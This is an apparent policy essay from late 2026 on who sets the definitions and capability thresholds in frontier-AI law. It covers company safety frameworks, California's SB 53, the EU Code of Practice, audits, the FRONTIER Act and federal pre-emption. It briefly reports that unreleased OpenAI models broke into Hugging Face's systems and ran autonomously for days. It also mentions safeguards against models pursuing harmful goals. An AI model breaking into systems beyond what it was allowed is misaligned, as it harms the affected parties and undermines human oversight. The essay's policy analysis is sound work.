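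Microsoft and OpenAI could tolerate a vague definition of AGI because they could renegotiate it, and they did so before it caused a lawsuit between them. A company facing prosecution under a safety law cannot renegotiate an unclear definition, and neither can the people the law protects. Microsoft also had billions of dollars at stake, which gave it a strong reason to challenge a false declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI. Under a statute, a company might instead falsely deny that its model meets the definition, and nobody with comparable access to the model would have the same reason to challenge that denial. A regulator would therefore need the power to test the model.

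## Letting companies set the thresholds

The company that trains a model is usually the first to learn what it can do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. To find this out itself, an agency would have needed access to Astra and staff who could run the tests.

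Companies can also act quickly on what they learn. OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools once it reached that conclusion, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By 18 August it had also tightened security on its research computers and paused much of the work that did not yet meet the new requirements. A US agency would usually need far longer to revise a regulation.

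Developers can also test more than the public product. OpenAI tests a version of each model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. It runs that version at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. An outsider who tested only the public product could mistake a refusal for an inability. Even with these tests, OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

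These are good reasons to let companies propose thresholds and run the tests, but weaker reasons to let a company decide alone that its model has not crossed a threshold, because crossing one can delay a product worth billions of dollars.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework links a level of capability to a test, a decision-maker and a set of safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's definition of a catastrophe has a far lower threshold, so a developer that assessed only the disasters in OpenAI's definition would not meet its duties under SB 53.

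OpenAI rates a model High if it would significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical if it would create an unprecedented one. In biology, a High model gives someone with basic technical training "meaningful" help in making a known threat, compared with what that person could have done with the tools of 2021. President Biden's 2023 order did not specify a baseline for comparison. OpenAI does, although people can still disagree about how much help is meaningful.

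OpenAI first runs automated tests on a new model, using score thresholds it has set in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a level, or ask for a closer study, such as a laboratory trial. The group weighs all the evidence, so a high score alone does not decide the outcome. It then recommends safeguards to the company's leadership, which can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

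A model rated High needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would "halt further development" until it had specified those safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* have the same four parts. Anthropic's policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones that could be far deadlier.

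| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability level | High and Critical | For weapons, CB-1 and CB-2 | "Critical capability levels" in several areas |
| Test | Automated tests with preset pass marks, then closer study | Expert testing, and trials that compare people with and without the model | "Early warning" tests that raise an alert before a model reaches the level |
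| Decision-maker | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Traditionally the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | Internal review councils |
| Safeguard | Protection against misuse and theft, and at Critical also controls during development | Filters that block dangerous requests, and stronger protection of the model's weights | Stronger security for the weights, and a written safety argument before release |

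These levels are not interchangeable, and the companies don't all track the same risks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework because the risk did not fit its criteria for severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead deal with it through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation. If a statute had required each company to follow its own thresholds, Google DeepMind would have had a legal duty to watch for manipulation, but OpenAI would not.

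### How company thresholds become law

SB 53 comes close to letting companies set the thresholds. It sets no capability thresholds itself and requires large frontier developers to define their own in a framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 30 of 50 hacking tasks, and its new model completes 33. Releasing the model without the safeguards would break the law. But it could apparently raise the threshold to 40, release the model lawfully and publish its reasons within the month, as long as it did not mislead anyone. The Attorney General can enforce the current threshold but has no power to reject a new one.

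The EU's version is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Signatories whose models have systemic risk write a framework and set their own "systemic risk tiers". According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. If a model passes the highest tier, its developer therefore has to add a new one. Signatories must also leave a safety margin, so the developer in the example might have to act at 25 tasks instead of 30.

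Companies still choose how much risk they regard as acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that they must do so in advance, because a company then cannot adjust its tolerance just before a release. Signatories may still update their frameworks, which weakens this protection, but they must record how and why they made each change and give the Commission's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days.

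If the developer in the example had signed the Code and raised its threshold from 30 tasks to 40, officials could object that the new tier was not "appropriate" or that the framework was no longer state of the art. They could also check whether the company complies with the Act itself, because adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that it does. But the European Commission has told signatories that it will focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, so much depends on how hard its staff press companies to justify their tiers. The independent experts who led the drafting wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

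The Code also requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to set tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company that leaves persuasion out of its own framework, as OpenAI did, still needs a tier for manipulation in Europe.

Signatories also meet in a taskforce. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered copyright and the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on tiers, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. If signatories agreed on common tiers there, regulators could compare models from different companies, but the companies would still be helping to write the tiers they had to follow.

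A legal duty to have a framework does not guarantee a good one. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, published a framework template with example wording and blanks, based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. METR warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company could include every required heading and still set thresholds that its models would not reach for years.

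### What companies did when models reached the thresholds

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it put stronger protections around Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Companies do sometimes choose the stricter category when in doubt. But both companies could still sell their models once the safeguards were in place, so these decisions are weak evidence of what a company would do if the stricter category kept a product off the market.

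OpenAI's classification soon led to a dispute about which safeguards it required. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts accused the company of leaving out safeguards against misalignment, which protect against the model itself pursuing harmful goals. OpenAI replied that these applied only when a High cybersecurity rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy.

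OpenAI's framework gives both sides some support. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the description of the risk, while the list of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use and doesn't mention autonomy. But another table calls for a report on misalignment when a model combines autonomy with a High rating, which fits OpenAI's reading, the one that required less of the company. Under SB 53, a court might have to choose between the two readings, and a legislature that makes companies follow their own frameworks should expect such disputes over documents that no legislative drafter has checked.

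The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July reportedly operated on their own for days, which, according to Fortune, would seem to meet the autonomy condition. Those models had not been released, so the incident shows the limits of thresholds that mainly trigger duties before release. It does not prove that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, which was not one of the models involved.

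Astra was a harder test of the framework. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave Astra that rating on 1 September, 25 days after the company first said it could not rule out the rating. Two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections against harmful hacking.

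The classification placed a real burden on OpenAI. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It told the public about the possible Critical rating within a day of reaching its conclusion, though it could have waited for more evidence.

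It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. The April 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the company had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, and most of the document dated back to 2023.

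OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls. If those controls amounted to the missing Critical standard, OpenAI could resume the paused work as soon as it met them. Otherwise, the framework required OpenAI to halt all work on Astra, at least from the day it rated Astra Critical. Outsiders cannot tell from OpenAI's announcements whether the controls amounted to that standard, because OpenAI wrote the rule, designed the controls and judged whether they were good enough.

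The episode also provides no evidence about models that a company wrongly rates below a threshold, since outsiders don't hear of those. There is some evidence, however, that OpenAI will delay a product. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said that it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that models now had to pass a safety review before each new stage of development and release.

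Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge before any model had forced Anthropic to choose whether to keep it, and the company no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic made the change openly and now publishes risk reports and plans for improving safety. The change does not show that Anthropic has released a dangerous model, but it does show that a company can withdraw its strictest commitment as competition makes that commitment harder to keep. SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent this.

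OpenAI has had a related clause since April 2025. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own safeguards. It must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. For example, if the competitor's safeguards stopped 80% of misuse attempts and OpenAI's stopped 99%, OpenAI could lower its figure to 85% and still be more protective, provided it judged the extra risk to be small. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would influence the others' safeguards.

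### Outside checks on a company's classification

The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold usually work for its developer, which loses time and money if they decide that it has. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe classification by developers as fast but not independently verified, and propose that an independent body certify it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other industries have a poor record of "grading their own homework", and that the public cannot simply check for itself because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential.

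Outside evaluation helps most if the company cannot decide whether it happens. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises independent testing only if it considers deeper testing warranted and such testing is available and feasible. Signatories of the European Code have less discretion. If they release a model without involving an independent evaluator, they must justify this to the AI Office. After release, they must usually give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

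In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and committed the company to "embedded" evaluators. These outsiders would have desks, company laptops and much the same access as its internal risk staff, and would be free to publish what they found. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, objected that much of what Amodei described had been law in the EU since August 2025. That is true of the duties to test models and reduce their risks, but the AI Act does not require developers to embed outside evaluators. Embedded evaluators could see a borderline result while staff were still debating it, whereas an auditor who arrived later might see only the final report. The commitment is voluntary, so Anthropic could end it.

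The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed it on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* describes four layers of control in the accord. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks the controls, outside auditors or evaluators assess them, and an independent committee of the board reviews the reports.

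The accord sets no capability thresholds, creates no regulator and has no penalties. Each company decides what counts as a dangerous capability and, apparently, chooses its own auditor. President Trump told reporters that the companies "have to self-police". A company that ignored the accord would mainly risk its reputation, though it might also give a plaintiff useful evidence in a negligence case. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

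A working check needs both compulsory audits, which Illinois has, and a system for designating auditors, which California plans. A statute requiring an annual audit by a designated auditor would combine the two and make it harder for a company to choose an auditor it expected to be lenient.

An auditor can verify that a developer applied its threshold of 30 hacking tasks and ran the test properly. But if the auditor isn't allowed to judge whether 30 was a sensible number, a developer with a threshold of 45 will pass just as easily. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures instead of only checking the company's. They also want limits on staff moving between companies and audit firms, new ways of paying auditors, and an official body that can take away an auditor's accreditation.

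Even good auditors could not yet catch every deception. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible and the lowest is the best of current practice. At the lowest level, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company, so for now an audit is more likely to find a careless misclassification than a deliberate one.

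Outside checks do not remove the competitive pressure on careful companies. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI called in late 2026 for leading developers to share thresholds, so that caution would not put a company at a commercial disadvantage. Each developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing the next threshold. At the first threshold, it would have to show that it could monitor its systems' behaviour well enough. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, but accepted that perplexity would not measure whether a model was controllable.

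Competitors that agree to limit their products can break antitrust law, even if their purpose is safety. Amodei has therefore asked the US government to mediate such talks or to permit them through a narrow waiver.

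## Letting governments and standards bodies set the definitions

Competitors do not need an antitrust waiver to obey the same law. If a legislature requires extra safeguards for any model that completes 30 of 50 hacking tasks, each developer knows its rivals have to pay for them too, and developers do not have to negotiate the threshold privately. One company's carelessness then does not excuse the others for weakening their own protections.

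A developer that sets its own threshold also decides how much risk to impose on outsiders, who have no vote in the company. Its engineers may know more than anyone about what the model can do, but that gives them no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for a better product. Legislators can choose badly too, but they make their decisions in public, and voters can remove them.

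Public classification also gives a company a way to appeal. The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce halt work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would also have to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it. The provisional order would stay in force during the hearing but lapse after 45 days at most unless a final order replaced it. The developer could challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington.

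The developer has these rights, but a hospital that believed the Secretary should have stopped a model would have no equivalent hearing. A legislature can write the threshold without requiring officials to run every test. It can leave the developer to test its model, provided that officials can check the results.

### Legislatures

Public bodies differ a good deal in how quickly they can write a definition and how well it survives a challenge.

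| Who writes the definition | Speed | Expertise | Legal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Months to many years | Mostly borrowed from witnesses and advisers | Courts can overturn it only for breaking a higher law |
| US agency | Usually six months to more than four years | Can hire specialists | Binding if the agency stays within the power Congress gave it |
| US president, by executive order | Days or weeks | Supplied by the agencies | Directs federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it |
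| European Commission, by delegated act | Probably several months | Its own staff, a research centre and a scientific panel | Binding, but Parliament or the Council can block it |
| European standards bodies | Years so far | Mostly experts from industry | Voluntary, but following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance |

Legislatures can sometimes act quickly. According to Maldonado, New York's legislature removed the $100 million cost test and the coverage of distilled models from the original RAISE Act in March 2026, before the law had taken effect. Congress has moved more slowly. On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that included the rules later moved into the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split up the draft because a single bill would have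 gone to as many as eight House committees. By mid-September, none of the resulting bills had reached the House floor.

### American agencies

A US agency that wants to change a definition normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, answer them, issue a final rule and then wait 30 to 60 days. White House review of economically important rules can add several months. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports an internal estimate by the Food and Drug Administration that its rules take 3.5 years on average. If the largest training runs keep growing four- or fivefold a year, they would grow more than a hundredfold in that time.

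Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline or letting an agency collect comments after a rule takes effect. Agencies can also skip steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2023. For decades, another agency used the same exception to set weekly volume limits on some farm products because it could not predict the market a month ahead. An agency might make a similar argument about benchmarks that models outgrow within months, although a court could ask why it had not planned for that.

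The Supreme Court also limited what an agency can put in a definition when it ended *Chevron* deference in 2024, because judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If Congress copied the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047, which based its test on the performance of large 2024 models, an agency might publish a new compute figure each year to show which models qualified. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that developers could challenge those figures unless the statute clearly authorised them.

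Congress can avoid this by explicitly granting the power to set definitions. Van Arsdale and Frazier note that the American pesticide statute defines a "pest" to include any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) declares to be one. A frontier law could cover any model that a named official declares to be a frontier model, much as the European Commission can designate models below the EU's compute threshold.

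Giving an agency such broad authority might conflict with the non-delegation doctrine, which prevents Congress from transferring its legislative power. But Congress only has to provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices, and courts have accepted instructions as loose as an order to regulate fairly and equitably. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Some justices want a stricter test that would leave agencies only the details, but the Court kept the lenient one in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A statute telling an agency to define "superintelligence" however it liked would still risk being struck down, especially if developers could go to prison for building it.

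Under the major questions doctrine, judges will not assume that Congress gave an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless the statute clearly says so. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used this doctrine to reject a rule on carbon emissions from power plants.

*Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical case in which Congress requires licences for frontier models and lets the Commerce Department update the "technical conditions" that define them. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, until someone invents a kind of AI that reaches leading abilities with little compute. The department then adds a capability test. A court might decide that the power to update technical conditions was not clear enough to support such a large expansion. Drafters can reduce this risk by stating in the statute that the agency may use tested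 capability, spending or numbers of users as well as compute.

### The European Commission

Under Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, the Commission must amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can raise or lower the threshold. It has to consult experts from the member states and then send the act to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the act within three months, a period they can extend by another three, but neither can rewrite it. They can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts.

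The Commission does not appear to have used this power by early December 2026. The threshold was still 10^25 when Maldonado described it this year, after Illinois had begun regulating frontier models. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, but no amendment has followed. The Commission has researched benchmarks but has not given any of them legal force. A developer just above the threshold could complain that the Commission is neglecting its duty, but the words "when necessary" leave it a lot of room to wait.

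The Commission selects a scientific panel of 60 experts to advise it, all of whom must be independent of AI providers. The panel can send the Commission a qualified alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, but the Commission decides what to do.

### Standards bodies

Harmonised standards can determine how much work the high-risk label involves, though not which systems receive it. The AI Act requires human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, and a standard can turn those requirements into procedures and measurements that engineers can use.

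The Commission asked two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk systems. Their members are national standards organisations, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, which send delegates to a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. Consultants, academics and employees of technology companies do much of the drafting. Trade unions and consumer groups can take part, but the national delegations cast the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of business influence, found in early 2025 that slightly more than half of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies.

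Members of standards committees know how companies build and test software, which most legislators do not. But a committee meets for years, and a large company can pay several employees to attend, while a small charity may struggle to send one. The resulting standards can have considerable legal effect. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest required access to them, although standards bodies usually sell their documents.

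The committee has also been late. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission made its request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and another in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, while the rest were still in development. If standards bodies fail to deliver, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. This would be faster, but the Commission would have to find the technical knowledge elsewhere.

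By October, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to its Code of Practice instead, but only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance. A developer that follows the whole Code therefore has less legal protection than it would get from following a harmonised standard.

The US Congress can define a legal term by reference to an outside standard, including the standard's future editions. Van Arsdale and Frazier give the example of the federal food and drug statute, which defines "drug" partly by reference to current and future editions of the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference work that an independent organisation publishes. An agency regulation has to name a particular version. If an agency defined a frontier model by version 1 of a hacking test, version 2 would have no effect until the agency issued another rule.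 Congress could adopt the test "as revised", but a private organisation could then change which companies had legal duties without any official approving the change.

### Keeping a definition current

For its yearly review, California's Department of Technology accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". SB 53 requires the department's recommendations to align with any definition in federal law, as far as this is consistent with the act's purposes. The recommendations do not bind the Legislature.

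Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) write the definition. CAISI is a Commerce Department office that already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It would consult companies, base the definition on dangerous capabilities and revise it regularly. CAISI has better access to technical evidence than a legislature, but a law that imposes duties during training would still need a compute or spending threshold, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

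The Great American AI Act draft would have moved in this direction by establishing CAISI in statute, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. However, CAISI's task was to write voluntary guidelines, which cannot change a statutory definition. Congress would have to explicitly grant the power to make Maldonado's proposal binding.

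An executive order on AI security from June 2026 relies on developers to share models with the government voluntarily. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places the order among the events that preceded the congressional draft. A voluntary scheme can work with a loose definition, since a company that is unsure whether its model qualifies can share it or decline without breaking the law. What the government learns from those models may help it write a better definition later. But it will see only the models that companies choose to share, and it cannot use the order to classify a reluctant developer. Executive orders also end easily, and President Biden's AI order of October 2023 lasted less than fifteen months.

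An expiry date can also force legislators to update a law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June draft's transparency and audit rules would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. Legislators would have had to revisit the definitions, but if they had failed to agree, the duties would have disappeared along with the outdated wording.

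### The definitions in the two federal texts

Both federal texts use California's threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, but they define a large developer differently. The June draft used annual revenue above $500 million, as California does. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need assessments by licensed outside organisations.

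The spending test changes which companies count as large. A frontier model developer that has earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would be large under the FRONTIER Act but not in California. One that earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI over three years would be large in California but not under the bill. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion and sold nothing would not be large under either definition, since the bill requires revenue as well as spending.

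The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others. The review would consider progress in training methods, which is usually a reason to lower a threshold. If a new method made models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations as dangerous as today's frontier models, the Under Secretary could leave the threshold where it was, but only Congress could lower it.

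Sponsors had some reason to write the power this way, since smaller developers would know that an official could not bring them under the law by regulation. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". The drawback is that the definition is easy to narrow if it covers too much but very hard to widen if it covers too little. A critic made a similar complaint in an August post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, and also expected the new office to be underpowered.

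The Under Secretary would have more freedom to define other terms. Within 180 days, the office would have to set criteria for when a change to a model is "substantial" and so triggers a new risk assessment. The outside organisations would judge whether a very large developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore be acceptable at a level of risk that would rule out a less useful one.

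The July text also has drafting mistakes that could cause disputes. It numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but refers to them elsewhere by letter, so the power to raise the compute threshold applies to a "subsection (l)" that does not exist. A court would probably read l, the twelfth letter, as referring to the twelfth definition, "frontier model". The definition of "affiliate" is more troublesome. Read literally, it covers only companies linked "through an intermediary", which leaves out a subsidiary that a parent owns directly. A rich parent could argue that its own revenue does not count toward the AI subsidiary's total.

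Congress may fix these problems, because the bill is changing. Democrats won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Trahan published a summary of the new version on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month.

### Federal pre-emption

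The July version of the FRONTIER Act includes pre-emption, meaning that federal law would displace some state law. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate organisations that use AI and protect children. According to Trahan's office, federal rules would displace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

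The bill uses a much broader definition for pre-emption than for its own duties. The federal duties apply to frontier developers, but the limit on state law protects any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, apart from organisations that only deploy one. A company that trains a model using 5 × 10^25 operations would have no duty to report incidents under the bill, and a state could not impose one either, because the ban on state incident reporting covers incidents involving any AI model. A drafter who wants federal law to replace state law should normally use the same definition for the federal duties and for pre-emption.

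Trahan's November summary would make the federal rules a minimum and preserve state laws that protect people more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But people may disagree about which law is more protective. One state might require only an incident report but apply that duty to every model above 10^25 operations, while the federal law required reports, frameworks and audits above 10^26. The state law would cover more models but require less for each. The statute should specify whether judges should compare whole laws or individual duties.

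The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the commission it had no authority to do this. An agency's regulation can override state law if Congress has given the agency power over the subject, but a general policy statement is a much weaker basis for doing so.

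### Shared definitions

States can adopt similar wording without Congress. New York and Illinois copied California, and Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill, HB 286, that used the same compute and revenue figures but failed in the state Senate this year. A developer that has worked out whether its model is a frontier model in California has therefore already done most of the analysis it needs for New York.

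Copied definitions may not stay the same. A New York judge does not have to follow a Californian court's reading of identical words. If California raises its threshold after the yearly review and the other states do not, a model could lose its frontier status in California but keep it in the others. States that copy California's wording also copy any mistakes or gaps in it.

The most widely shared definition in AI law comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Congress wrote the US federal definition of AI into a 2020 statute, using nearly the same words as the OECD's 2019 text. It defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. The OECD revised its text in 2023 to add "content" to the list of outputs and allow objectives to be implicit, and EU legislators followed the newer version in the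 AI Act.

American and European law therefore borrowed from the same source at different times. The FRONTIER Act refers to the 2020 statute for the meaning of "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence model", but that statute does not define a model. The 2020 statute also lacks the word "content", so a developer could argue that software which writes stories is not AI. The argument is weak, since language models work by predicting text, but the newer wording would prevent it. Updating the 2020 statute, as the White House has considered under Executive Order 14434, might not change the FRONTIER Act's definition, because courts often read a reference to a particular section as fixing its wording on the day the new law passes. Congress would have to state that later changes apply.

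The benefits of uniformity depend on the kind of law. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, warned that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules would cost smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a good argument about chatbots or hiring software, which a small company may sell in every state. It is much weaker for frontier laws, since very few companies can train a model with 10^26 operations and all of them can afford lawyers. The trade group also estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

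At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, defended variation among state laws because it lets legislators test approaches that Congress could later adopt. He also objected to freezing state law for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Even without a freeze, uniform definitions are hard to change because every legislature that shares the wording has to amend it.

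Legislators could get much of the benefit of a shared definition by agreeing on how to measure a model and letting each jurisdiction set its own threshold. The EU and California currently count training compute differently. With a common method, a developer would calculate its total once and compare it with each threshold. Regulators could compare the figures companies reported to them, and either side could change its threshold without the other's agreement.

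## How lobbying has changed the wording

Before one legislature copies another's definition, companies, governments and campaigners have usually spent months asking for changes to the original. Readers can trace their influence by comparing the drafts in date order and checking which of the same few hypothetical models each one covers. They can then look for earlier requests for the same changes in letters to the bill's author, consultation responses, lobbying registers and press reports. A request that matches a change in date and content suggests influence, although the drafter may have had other reasons.

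Industry influence on a rule is not always regulatory capture. To show capture, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss ask in their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* for evidence that the rule moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this and worked for it. A company that points out a real mistake does not meet this test, even if the correction saves it money. A change that corrects a real mistake but goes further than necessary is harder to judge.

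### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to place safety duties on the developers of "covered models". Its co-sponsors, the outside organisations that promote a bill in California, included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, so safety campaigners were involved as well as companies.

Suppose model A takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and costs $167 million. Model B takes as many operations but costs $80 million because computing has become cheaper. Model C takes only 3 × 10^25 operations and costs $42 million, but better methods make it as capable as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

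| Version | Test for a covered model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate version, May 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance to a 2024 model above that figure | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| June 5, 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Final version, August 2024 | The same, but an agency could change the compute figure from 2027 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

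The June 5 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required covered models to cost more than $100 million to train, which made no difference to the models of the time. On chips like Nvidia's H100, 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million unless the price of a chip-hour is below about $1.44. The requirement mattered for later models and weakened the agency's power. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, so a cheaper training run would have stayed outside the law however far the agency lowered the compute threshold.

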